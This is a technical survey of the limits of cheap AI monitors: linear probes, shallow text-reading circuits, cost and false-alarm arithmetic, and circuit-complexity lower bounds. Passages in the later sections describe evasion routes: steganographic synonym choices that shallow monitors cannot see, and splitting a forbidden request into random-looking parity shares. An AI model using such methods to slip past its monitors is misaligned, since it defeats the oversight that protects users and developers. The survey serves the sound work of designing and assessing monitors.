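# Limits on what computationally cheap monitors can detect about model behavior

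## What a cheap monitor is, and how its cost and coverage are measured

A monitor is a classifier that scores some property of a large language model's behavior, such as whether the model is helping someone break into a computer network. Companies that run these models, which power chatbots and coding agents, handle far more conversations than people could read, so they rely on monitors to pick out the few that need attention. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes monitoring as a way to catch mistakes and unauthorized actions in time to intervene, and adds that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

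The obvious way to monitor a language model is to have a second one read its conversations, which can be accurate but is expensive. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) puts the cost of screening one of Anthropic's models with a smaller one at about 25% of the larger model's running cost. A cheap monitor costs a tiny fraction of that, usually because it reads numbers the watched model has already computed. Such monitors are in regular use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, below a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. Working out what cheap monitors can detect, and what they must miss however well they are trained, takes both mathematics and measurement.

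### What a monitor reads

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, which passes through a stack of L layers. Every layer adjusts the vector, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens, so midway through the stack a token's vector can reflect the conversation before it. These vectors are the model's activations, and d is its width. One run through the stack is a forward pass, which ends with the model assigning a probability to every possible next token. To write a reply, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

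*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors by their input. A text monitor, typically a second language model, reads the tokens going into and out of the monitored model. An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that reads the model's activations. It can score each token during the same forward pass that produces it, so it can raise an alarm in the middle of a reply. But it needs access to the model's internals, and developers train each probe for one particular model.

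Either way, a monitor is a function s that turns an input x into a number s(x), together with a threshold t. It raises an alarm when s(x) is greater than t. For a linear probe the function is

s = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the vector of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 so that the score reads as a probability. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) read a single layer from the middle of the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined the activations of all layers into one long vector and found that probes on fewer layers let more attacks through.

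### Coverage, false alarms and base rates

Coverage, or recall, is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags at a given threshold, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the FPR at the same threshold.

Because harmful exchanges are rare, even a monitor with a low FPR can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall and an FPR of 0.1%. The monitor catches 9 of the 10 harmful exchanges but also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At an FPR of 5%, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms for the same 9 true ones. A monitor's performance therefore matters only at low FPR. How low the FPR must be depends on what an alarm triggers.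 A monitor that blocks replies needs a very low FPR, while one that only passes exchanges to a monitor that uses more compute can tolerate a higher one. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, escalated about 5.5% of live traffic, in a system that ultimately flagged 0.05%.

Researchers often summarize a monitor across all thresholds with a single number, the AUROC. It is the probability that a random true case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

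AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ and S⁻ are the two scores. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. The trouble is that a high AUROC is compatible with no useful coverage at all. If 1% of harmless exchanges score above every harmful one, and the rest score below, the AUROC is 0.99, yet at any FPR under 1% the recall is zero.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe on an AI agent whose tools returned text containing malicious instructions. The probe ranked individual runs with an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed the instructions. The sample is small, and the two figures are not strictly comparable because the 5% limit applied to groups of ten attempts at a task, whereas the AUROC applied to single runs. For a fairer summary, some researchers measure only the low-FPR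 end of the ROC curve. Alfano and colleagues use the area up to an FPR of 10%, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, which gives the strictest thresholds more weight.

A monitor's false positive rate depends on whether it is counted per token, per reply or per conversation. A monitor that checks a long task ten times, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, will raise at least one false alarm on 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of harmless tasks if the checks are independent. If they are not, the figure can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A monitor with a low false positive rate per token can therefore still flag too many harmless conversations to be usable.

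A strict threshold also takes a lot of harmless data to set. Suppose that developers place the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. If the true FPR at some threshold is α, the chance that all m cases stay below it is (1 − α)^m. To be 95% confident that the FPR is no worse than α, developers need

m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α).

This gives 59 cases for α = 5%, as Gao notes, and 2,995 for α = 0.1%. One of Gao's tests, on an agent using a web application, had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to certify even a 10% threshold.

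All of these rates depend on how the data was labeled. Alfano and colleagues used labels from a language model that made several calls per passage. When they checked by hand the alarms counted as false inside harmful conversations, many seemed to be real harm that the labeling model had missed. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report coverage at a 1% FPR as the share of a stronger classifier's flagged conversations that their method also flags, so the figure leaves out any misuse that both classifiers miss.

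### What a monitor costs

The usual unit of computing cost is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A forward pass uses each of the model's N parameters (its learned numbers) about once per token, in one multiplication and one addition, so it costs about 2N FLOPs per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the fuller formula

C ≈ 2N + 2 · L · n · d,

where n is the number of tokens in the context. The second term, the cost of looking back over earlier tokens, is relatively small as long as d is greater than n/12. At a width of 4,096 that holds up to about 49,000 tokens. Conversations with agents can be several times longer (the longest in Alfano and colleagues' data had 221,000 tokens), and for them 2N understates what a separate monitor costs. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts the active ones.

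A linear probe has one weight for each activation it reads, so running it on all L layers of a model of width d takes about 2Ld FLOPs per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calculates about 377,000 FLOPs per token for a probe on 46 layers of width 4,096. A forward pass through Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google that could serve as a separate text monitor, takes about 8 billion FLOPs per token, or some 21,000 times as many.

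The same arithmetic applies to the more elaborate probe that Alfano and colleagues built for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active on each token. Their probe has roughly 350,000 parameters and reads one layer of width 5,120.

| What runs | Formula | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer of width 5,120 | 2d | about 10 thousand |
| Linear probe, 46 layers of width 4,096 | 2Ld | about 377 thousand |
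| Recurrent probe with 350,000 parameters | 2N | about 700 thousand |
| Separate model with 4 billion parameters | 2N | about 8 billion |
| Beam itself, 23 billion active parameters | 2N | about 46 billion |

Some monitors use the watched model itself to do the checking. Zhang and colleagues append a short instruction after each reply and have the model assess the conversation. The model's computations for the conversation are still in memory, so it only has to process the instruction and generate a few tokens. This takes much more computation than a probe but much less than processing the whole text from scratch, as a separate model must.

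A monitor that uses few FLOPs can still slow a system down. When Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on the same chips as Beam with 64 simultaneous users, throughput fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, because the system held back each token until its score arrived. Moving the probe to its own chip cut the throughput loss to 0.6% but required an additional chip. Based on arithmetic alone, the probe should have added less than 0.01% overhead. For monitors that need the least computation, the overhead therefore depends mainly on scheduling and data movement, and halving the probe's arithmetic would barely reduce it.

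### Why information can be present and still out of reach

A model's activations contain only information that is already in its input text. The model computes them from that text by a fixed procedure, so anyone with the full text, the model's weights and enough computing power could reproduce them exactly. This follows a general result in information theory, the data processing inequality, which states that for any function f, f(X) carries no more information about a property Y than X does. Gao applies this result to monitors: a text monitor with unlimited computing power would do at least as well as any probe, provided it sees everything the model saw, including hidden instructions.

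The inequality is not relevant to cheap monitors because they have very limited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. The messages contain the enemy's full plans in the classical sense, because a reader with unlimited computation could break the code, but a reader who can't break it learns nothing. Decrypting the messages adds no information in the classical sense, but it makes the information usable.

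Their definition makes this exact. Fix a class V of predictors, for example all linear probes on a given layer. Each predictor gives a probability for the property Y, and its log loss is −log of the probability that it gave to the true answer, so confident mistakes cost the most. Write H(Y | X) for the lowest average loss that any member of V can reach when it sees the input X, and H(Y) for the lowest that any member can reach without seeing it. The usable information, which they call V-information, is the difference:

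I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Suppose half of all messages mention an attack. Without reading a message, the best prediction is 50%, for a loss of one bit. A reader of the plain text who is always right and 99% confident has a loss of about 0.01 bits, so the plain text holds about 0.99 bits of usable information. A reader who sees only the coded text and cannot break the code still predicts 50%, so the coded text holds no usable information for that reader.

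If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals classical mutual information, and the data processing inequality holds. For smaller classes the inequality can fail, and computation can create usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that activations can hold a great deal of information about a property but almost none that linear predictors can use, if they encode the property in a highly non-linear way. Usable information is an average over inputs, so like the AUROC it does not determine what a monitor catches at an FPR of 0.1%.

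A probe that uses little compute relies on the computation of the model it monitors. The model's layers use tens of billions of operations per token to turn text into activations, and a property that no small classifier could work out from the text may be readable from those activations with a simple weighted sum. This works only if the model has computed the property and represented it in a form the probe can read. The probe must compute anything else itself, with perhaps a few hundred thousand operations.

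Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested how much monitors gain from reading activations from the original run rather than from a later pass over the text. They compared monitors that read the original activations with monitors that read the same model's activations on a transcript they had paraphrased, reformatted or put under a new system prompt. The task was to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed the model's answer. The original activations were consistently better, but by at most 0.014 AUROC over the best of the altered versions. Most of the information these monitors used could therefore be recovered by having the model read the conversation again. Rereading requires another forward pass, so the main advantage of the original activations is that they have already been computed.

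### Three meanings of "cannot detect"

"This monitor cannot detect that property" can be any of three claims, and the sections that follow name the one that each result supports.

A *worst-case limit* means that no monitor in the class gets every input right. For example, no linear probe that reads two bits can raise an alarm when exactly one of them is 1 and stay silent otherwise. With weights u and v and constant b, the probe would need u + b > 0 and v + b > 0 to raise the alarms, and b ≤ 0 and u + v + b ≤ 0 to stay silent. Adding the first pair gives u + v + 2b > 0, but adding the second gives u + v + 2b ≤ 0, a contradiction. A probe that raises an alarm whenever either bit is 1 is still right on three of the four inputs. A worst-case limit guarantees that some error exists but does not establish how common it is. Even if the error is rare, a user who knows where it occurs may be able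 to steer toward it.

Under an *average-case limit*, no monitor in the class beats chance on typical inputs. The clearest example is cryptography's pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret seed into a long string that looks random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition, under which any test that runs in feasible (polynomial) time raises an alarm with almost exactly the same probability on generated strings as on truly random ones. A polynomial-time monitor for generated strings therefore has recall equal to its FPR at every threshold, up to a negligible difference. The limit holds only for monitors without the seed, and it depends on the conjecture that such generators exist, which is unproved but central to cryptography.

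A *training failure* means only that developers looked for a good monitor in the class and did not find one. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, linear probes let through the most attacks when the developers trained them without two refinements, one that averages scores over neighboring tokens and one that concentrates the training on the highest-scoring tokens. With both refinements, probes of the same linear form did best, so the class already included better weights than the ones found without them.

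A failed probe can still be evidence about its whole class if there is enough data. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate of usable information from n labeled examples is off by at most

4R + 2B √(2 log(1/δ) / n),

where B bounds the size of the log loss and R measures how easily the class can fit pure noise in n examples. For simple classes both terms shrink roughly as 1/√n. The estimate assumes that training found the best predictor on the sample. For a linear probe with ordinary log loss that is a reasonable assumption, because the loss has no false minimum in which training could get stuck. For larger probes it is not guaranteed. And in every case the bound covers only inputs like those in the sample, which leaves out attacks that nobody has tried yet.

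## What shallow circuits reading the model's text cannot compute

A monitor that reads only the model's text can't use the intermediate results in the model's layers, so it has to do all the computation itself. Proofs from circuit complexity, a branch of computer science, show that some monitors of this kind must fail. Nearly all of these proofs apply to monitors that work in very few steps. There are almost no comparable proofs for monitors that take many steps but use little total computation, which is what "computationally cheap" usually means in practice.

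### A text monitor as a circuit

With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so 59,000 tokens make a string of about a million bits. A circuit is a network of gates, without loops, that takes such a string and outputs one bit, the alarm. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips a bit. The circuit's size is its number of gates, which measures the monitor's total work. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how many steps have to follow one another. NOT gates usually count toward neither.

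A circuit of depth two can check text for banned tokens. For each position in the text and each banned token, an AND gate checks whether the 17 bits at that position encode the token. A single OR gate then flags the text if any check succeeds. With 1,000 banned tokens and 59,000 positions, the circuit has about 59 million gates.

Each circuit handles inputs of one length, so theorists study families of circuits, one for each length n. AC0 is the class of problems that such a family can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates if the circuits' depth stays fixed as n grows and their size grows no faster than some power of n. The AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs. Checking text against a keyword list is in AC0, and so is applying a fixed rule that combines several such checks.

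### Parity

Suppose an agent writes a script with n lines that each either swap the contents of files A and B or leave them alone, followed by a line that deletes A. If a protected document starts in A, the script destroys it exactly when the number of swaps is even. If we write 1 for each of the n lines that swaps the files and 0 for each that doesn't, the monitor has to compute the parity of n bits, meaning whether the number of ones is odd.

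A depth-two circuit needs exponentially many gates to compute the parity of n bits. Suppose an OR of ANDs outputs 1 exactly when the number of ones is odd, and one of its AND gates does not depend on some bit. If that gate outputs 1 on an input, it still outputs 1 when that bit is flipped, but the flip changes the parity, so the circuit is wrong on one of the two inputs. Every AND gate that can output 1 must therefore depend on all n bits, which means it outputs 1 on exactly one input. Since 2^(n−1) inputs have an odd number of ones, the circuit needs 2^(n−1) AND gates, or about 550 billion for a 40-line script (n = 40).

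More depth helps a great deal. A circuit can split the bits into small groups, find the parity of each group, and then find the parity of the results. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that this is close to the best possible: a circuit of depth d for the parity of n bits has size at least

2^Ω(n^(1/(d−1))),

where Ω(x) stands for at least some constant times x. The table gives the bound for a million bits, leaving out the constant.

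| Depth d | n^(1/(d−1)) | 2 to that power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000,000 | about 10^301,030 |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 10^301 |
| 4 | 100 | about 10^30 |
| 5 | about 32 | about 3 billion |
| 7 | 10 | about 1,000 |

At depth seven the bound is already useless, because any circuit for parity has to read a million bits anyway.

Håstad's proof uses random restrictions, which fix most of the input bits by coin flips and leave the rest free. The method works because, as *Optimal Shallow Circuits for Majority* (2026) puts it, a restriction of parity is still a parity, while a small circuit loses depth. In outline:

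1. Let S be the circuit's size and let w be slightly more than log₂ S. A first mild restriction ensures that each gate in the bottom layer reads at most w bits.
2. Leave each remaining bit free with probability p = 1/(10w). Consider an OR of ANDs in which each AND reads at most w bits. Håstad's switching lemma states that, after the restriction, this subcircuit can become an AND of equally narrow ORs, except with probability at most (5pw)^w = 2^(−w), which is less than 1/S.
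3. There are at most S such subcircuits, so some restriction switches them all at once. Their new AND gates merge with the AND gates in the layer above, and the circuit loses one layer.
4. After d − 2 rounds the circuit has depth two and still computes parity, on about n/(10 · (10w)^(d−2)) free bits. The depth-two argument requires its gates to read all of those bits, so w must be at least that number.

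Solving for w gives w ≥ n^(1/(d−1))/10, which is Håstad's bound. The factor of 1/10 matters at realistic input lengths. At depth four with a million input bits, it reduces the guaranteed minimum circuit size from 10^30 gates to about a thousand.

Small AC0 circuits can't approximate parity well on average either. Håstad showed in 2014 that a circuit of depth d and size S agrees with parity on at most a fraction ½ + 2^(−Ω(n/(log S)^(d−1))) of n-bit inputs. If the bits are uniformly random, a small AC0 monitor for odd parity therefore has a recall almost equal to its false-positive rate.

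Majority, the function that checks whether more than half of the input bits are 1, is also hard for AC0 circuits. *The Exact Complexity of Majority in Depth-Three Circuits with Bottom Fan-in Three* (2026) gives 2^Θ(√n) as the size a depth-three circuit needs to compute majority on n bits, the same form as for parity. The hard inputs are those with nearly equal numbers of 1s and 0s. Miklós Ajtai showed in the 1980s that small constant-depth circuits can distinguish inputs with 60% 1s from inputs with 40% 1s, and a monitor rarely needs a finer distinction.

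### Gates that count in cycles

A MOD-p gate outputs 1 when the number of ones among its inputs is divisible by p. Adding parity (MOD-2) gates makes the script with two files easy, but not a similar script with three files. If each line either rotates the contents of A, B and C or leaves them alone, the document's final place depends on the number of rotations modulo 3. Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky proved in 1987 that MOD-2 gates do not help much with this. For any two different primes p and q, circuits of depth d with AND, OR, NOT and MOD-p gates need size 2^Ω(n^(1/(2d))) to count modulo q. Majority is also hard for these circuits.

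Restrictions don't work here, because fixing some of a parity gate's inputs leaves parity, or its negation, on the rest. Razborov and Smolensky replaced each gate with a polynomial in arithmetic modulo p. A MOD-p gate is already a polynomial of degree p − 1. They approximated an OR of any number of bits by multiplying the bits by random coefficients, adding them up modulo p, and raising the sum to the power p − 1. The result is always 0 if all the bits are 0, and 1 at least half the time otherwise. Combining k independent attempts gives a polynomial of degree k(p − 1) that is wrong with probability at most 2^(−k).

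Stacking d layers gives a polynomial of degree about k^d. If k is a little above log S, this polynomial agrees with the whole circuit on nearly all inputs. Smolensky showed that no polynomial of degree much below √n can agree with counting modulo q on that many inputs, so (log S)^d must be at least about √n, which gives the bound. The argument relies on division, which works modulo a prime but not modulo 6, so it does not extend to circuits with MOD-6 gates.

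### Majority gates

A majority gate outputs 1 if at least half of its inputs are 1. A threshold gate generalizes this by outputting 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches some threshold, so it is a linear probe on bits. TC0 is the class of problems that fixed-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve.

These gates make parity easy at depth two. For each k from 1 to n, let T_k be a gate that outputs 1 if the input has at least k ones. The sum

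T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − T₄ + …

is 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 when it is even, so one more gate that tests this sum finishes the job. The circuit has n + 1 gates, where an OR of ANDs needs more than 2^(n−1). There are even circuits with fewer than n threshold gates, as *Constant-Depth and Subcubic-Size Threshold Circuits for Matrix Multiplication* (2020) notes. The same trick, with other signs, counts modulo 3 or modulo anything else.

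András Hajnal and colleagues found in 1987 a function that defeats depth two even with majority gates. Suppose the first half of a text records which of n actions an agent took (bits x₁ to x_n), and the second half records which actions are forbidden (bits y₁ to y_n). The inner product modulo 2 is the parity of the number of forbidden actions taken:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_n y_n (mod 2).

Depth-two threshold circuits whose weights are whole numbers that grow no faster than a power of n provably need exponential size to compute this.

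A single gate in the first layer adds a weighted sum of the x bits to a weighted sum of the y bits. If its weights total at most W in absolute value, the x part takes at most 2W + 1 different values. For each value, the gate outputs 1 on a rectangle, which is a set of x strings combined with a set of y strings. On any rectangle, the numbers of inputs with odd and even inner products differ by at most a share 2^(−n/2) of all inputs. The gate's advantage over guessing the inner product is therefore only about W · 2^(−n/2). But if a majority vote of s gates is always right, at least one of them must have an advantage of about 1/s, so s must be at least about 2^(n/2)/W. With 100 actions and a total weight of 1,000, that is hundreds of billions of gates.

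Adding a third layer removes the difficulty. One layer of 100 AND gates finds the forbidden actions the agent took, and the parity circuit above computes the parity of their number with 101 more gates. A developer would almost never want that parity, though. A depth-two circuit can check whether the agent took *any* forbidden action, using 100 AND gates and one OR gate.

### Why so little is proved beyond this

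Later work removed the limit on weights from either layer alone. When both layers of a depth-two circuit can have arbitrary weights, the known lower bounds are only polynomial. Daniel Kane and Ryan Williams showed in 2016 that an easily computed function of n bits needs about n^1.5 gates. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR* (Nag, 2026) raised the bound on wires, the connections between gates, to roughly n³/log¹² n, though for a far harder function. At a million input bits, dividing by log¹² n makes this bound smaller than the number of inputs.

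For threshold circuits of larger fixed depth d, the best lower bound for parity is n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires with c ≈ 2.41, according to *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems. At depth five and a million bits, this is about 1.2 million wires, ignoring constants. *Bootstrapping Results for Threshold Circuits “Just Beyond” Known Lower Bounds* (Chen and Tell, 2018) shows that a slightly better bound for certain functions would prove that TC0 and NC1 are different classes. NC1 is the class of problems for circuits of logarithmic depth with two-input gates, and these functions are among the hardest in it. It would be enough to prove that they need n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires for every c > 1, however close to 1, and all large enough d.

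Razborov and Steven Rudich explained in 1994 why the known methods stop here. A lower-bound proof typically picks out a property that no function with small circuits has. In the parity proof, the property is roughly that the function stays complicated after most of its inputs have fixed values. They called a proof *natural* if its property meets two conditions:

- A random function has the property reasonably often.
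- A computer can check for the property in time polynomial in the length of the function's full table of outputs.

Pseudorandom functions use a secret key, and no efficient test can tell them from random functions. If the circuits can compute pseudorandom functions, a natural proof against those circuits would break the cryptography, because its natural property is an efficient test that random functions often pass and the pseudorandom ones never do. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold built candidate pseudorandom functions in TC0, so any proof of a superpolynomial bound for TC0 has to be non-natural unless those functions are insecure. *Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations* (2024) points out that this rules out both random restrictions and polynomials.

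A proof can avoid the natural proofs barrier by using a property that few functions have. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026) observes that an older depth-three bound for majority already does so. Another way to avoid the barrier is diagonalization, which constructs a function that differs from each small circuit in turn. In November 2026, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI used diagonalization to prove VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the technique should let these proofs avoid the barrier.

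AI is settling problems in this field so quickly that lists of open problems go out of date within weeks. In mid-2026, *Optimal Depth-Three Circuits for Inner Product* still described proving a depth-three lower bound above 2^Ω(√n) as a major open problem. By October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) included a result titled *Beyond the square-root exponent for depth-three circuits*. The same month, AI models refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the standard assumption that solving logic puzzles called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Their algorithm can also count solutions, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) has since used fast counting to prove new circuit lower bounds.

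None of these results separates TC0 from NC1, a problem that *TC0 wires* listed as open in August 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that even VP ≠ VNP does not imply a bound for ordinary circuits, because circuits that only add and multiply could be much weaker. He describes the general difficulty in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), where he writes that a proof that P ≠ NP has to show, among other things, that every possible set of neural network weights fails.

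The same gap affects small neural networks that read text. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that a few ReLU units, the standard units of such networks, can simulate a threshold gate. A network with a fixed number of layers can therefore compute anything a threshold circuit of similar depth can. Proving that such a network cannot detect a yes-or-no property is thus at least as hard as proving the missing bounds for TC0.

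### Text that looks random to every shallow monitor

Some sources of text have a strong pattern that every AC0 monitor misses on typical samples. Call a source of n-bit strings k-wise independent if any k positions, taken by themselves, behave like k fair coin flips. Mark Braverman proved in 2009, confirming a conjecture by Nathan Linial and Noam Nisan, that such a source looks random to AC0 even when k is tiny compared with n. For a circuit C of depth d and size m, and any error ε, it is enough that k ≥ (log(m/ε))^O(d²). Then

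|Pr[C(source) = 1] − Pr[C(coin flips) = 1]| ≤ ε.

If the harmful text comes from the source and the harmless text is random, the monitor's recall exceeds its false-positive rate by at most ε at any threshold.

The simplest case is an n-bit string whose first n − 1 bits are coin flips and whose last bit makes the number of ones even. Any n − 1 of its bits are perfectly random, so AC0 circuits cannot distinguish it from a random string, although a single parity gate can.

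A source can also have far less randomness than it appears to. For depth-two circuits, Louay Bazzi had already shown that k on the order of log²(m/ε) is enough. For a list of a million patterns and an error of one in a million, that is about 1,600, ignoring the constant. Such a source can be built by choosing a random polynomial of degree below 1,600 over a field with 2^20 elements, evaluating it at a million points, and keeping one bit of each value. Any 1,600 of the values are independent, so any 1,600 of the bits are too. The polynomial's 1,600 coefficients determine the entire million-bit string but take up only 32,000 bits.

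A monitor with parity gates detects this source easily. Every output bit is the parity of some of the 32,000 bits that determine the string, so any 32,001 output positions include a set whose parity is always 0. In random text, the parity of the same set is 1 half the time. A monitor that runs twenty such checks on separate groups of positions, and flags a string only if every parity is 0, catches every string from the source and has a false-positive rate of about one in a million.

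Braverman's theorem is about random bits, so it applies to ordinary text only indirectly. Suppose a model writes a very long document with many places where two synonyms fit equally well, and normally picks between them at random. It could instead pick in a k-wise independent pattern that carries a hidden message, and an AC0 monitor would miss the change. Converting each word to the choice behind it adds only a layer or two to the circuit, so a monitor that detected the change would contradict the theorem. But real models do not choose synonyms by fair coin flips, and for deeper circuits the theorem can require more independence than is possible. If log(m/ε) is about 40, even its fourth power is more than 2.5 million, so k would have to exceed the number of positions in a million-bit text.

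### Which monitors the bounds reach

Adding depth takes little computation. A program that reads the script line by line and flips one bit at each swap computes parity with one operation per line. A circuit of depth 12 can compute the parity of a million bits by finding the parity of each group of ten bits, then the parity of each group of ten results, and so on for six levels. Each group takes 512 AND gates and one OR gate, which comes to about 11,000 wires per token. That is less work than a linear probe on 46 layers, which uses 377,000 FLOPs per token. So only a monitor with very few layers cannot compute parity, and a developer who knew that the property mattered could add the layers with little extra computation.

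To show that a property takes more computation than a small monitor can do, theorists would need lower bounds on total circuit size at any depth, and they have very few. *The Exact Complexity of Majority in Depth-Three Circuits with Bottom Fan-in Three* gives the known range for majority as about 2.5n to 4.5n two-input gates. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved the first bound that grows faster than n for a problem of this kind. The bound is n times a power of log n, and it applies to element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all items in a list are different. Sorting the list solves the problem in on the order of n log n operations, so the bound cannot be much higher. The 350,000-parameter probe from the previous section uses about 700,000 FLOPs per token, or some 41,000 per bit of text,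 so a text monitor with the same amount of compute could easily solve element distinctness.

Some limits could still matter for realistic properties. If the script handles five files and each line can rearrange them in one of several ways, following the protected document through the script is among the hardest problems in NC1, by a theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986. TC0 circuits can do this for four files or fewer, but not for five if TC0 and NC1 are different. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes that difference as widely believed but unproved. Code and financial transfers can contain long chains of such steps. A sequential program can still follow them with very little computation, so the limit applies to monitors that process the whole text in a fixed number of layers.

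These bounds don't apply to a probe in the same way, because its input has already passed through the model's layers. As a function of the text, the probe and those layers form one much deeper circuit. That circuit also has limits, but they come from the model, not from the probe's few operations. For example, according to *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025), a transformer that writes at most a fixed number of reasoning tokens stays within TC0.

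An attacker can split a forbidden request into 20 strings of bits, 19 of them random and the last chosen so that the parity of the 20 bits at each position gives one bit of the request. Any 19 of the strings are random noise. A depth-two monitor of AND and OR gates needs more than 500,000 gates to compute each bit of the request. But the attack works only if the model can decode the request. The decoded request then appears either in the model's activations, where a probe may be able to read it, or in the text, if the model decodes it by writing out the steps.

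The bounds still matter for probes when the model has not computed the property. A model has probably computed where the document ends up if it wrote the file-swapping script to destroy the document. It may not have if it copied the script from a web page, because predicting the next token of a copied script does not require it. If the activations hold little more than the script's individual lines, the probe has to compute the parity itself. A linear probe cannot do this even for two lines, because it is a single threshold gate.

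## What a linear probe can read from activations

A linear probe computes a single weighted sum of the monitored model's activations, so what it can detect depends almost entirely on how the model represents information in them.

### Training a probe

To train a probe, developers run the watched model over labeled text and save the activation vector h at some layer for each example. The label y is 1 if the example has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training then searches for the weights w and constant b with the lowest average log loss, usually by gradient descent. Each step changes them by

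w ← w − η(s − y)h and b ← b − η(s − y),

where s is the probe's current score and η is a small step size. When a harmful example scores too low, s − y is negative, so the step adds a little of that example's activations to w, and similar activations score higher from then on.

The finished probe divides activation space with a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. The boundary is perpendicular to w, and a score depends only on which side of it the activations lie and how far away they are. Changing the threshold shifts the boundary without rotating it.

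In d dimensions, a flat boundary can split almost any d + 1 points in every possible way, so a linear probe on a layer of width 4,096 can fit 4,097 examples perfectly even if their labels are random. Only fresh examples show whether the probe has found the property. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) normally trained probes on 350 tokens per dimension, but that was too few for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small model of width 896. Probes trained on fewer than 450 tokens per dimension barely detected a signal that probes trained on more than 600 detected clearly. The failed probes agreed closely with one another, so agreement between training runs does not show that the probes had enough data.

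### Two bits that no flat boundary separates

Let x₁ be 1 if a user asked an agent to delete a file, and let x₂ be 1 if the agent deleted it. A monitor for mismatches should raise an alarm at (0, 1) and (1, 0) but not at (0, 0) or (1, 1). This is the XOR function, and each pair of points lies at diagonally opposite corners of a square.

No linear probe can do this, as the inequalities in the first section showed. Geometrically, the two pairs share the midpoint (½, ½). The weighted sum at that midpoint is the average of the sums at the two points in either pair, so it would have to be both above and below the threshold.

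Extra dimensions do not help by themselves. If a layer represents the bits as h = x₁a₁ + x₂a₂, for any vectors a₁ and a₂, the four points form a parallelogram whose diagonals still cross at their midpoints.

The problem vanishes if the model has done a little non-linear work. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so one such unit can compute max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only when both bits are 1. If the model writes this number along a third direction, the probe can compute

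x₁ + x₂ − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

which is exactly XOR. If the model has already given XOR a direction of its own, the probe only has to read that direction. In fact, moving any one corner off the plane of the other three is enough to make XOR linearly readable. A small move leaves only a narrow gap between the groups, though, and a probe needs more data to find it.

Even the AND of two conditions can be hard for a single linear probe to read when each condition is a linear boundary, because the region where both hold is a wedge. *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection* (2026) describes a family of properties that probes can read individually in d + 1 dimensions, but reading the AND of two of them with one probe takes exponentially more dimensions. A developer who knows which two properties matter can avoid this problem by running two probes and raising an alarm only when both fire.

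### Reading every parity at once

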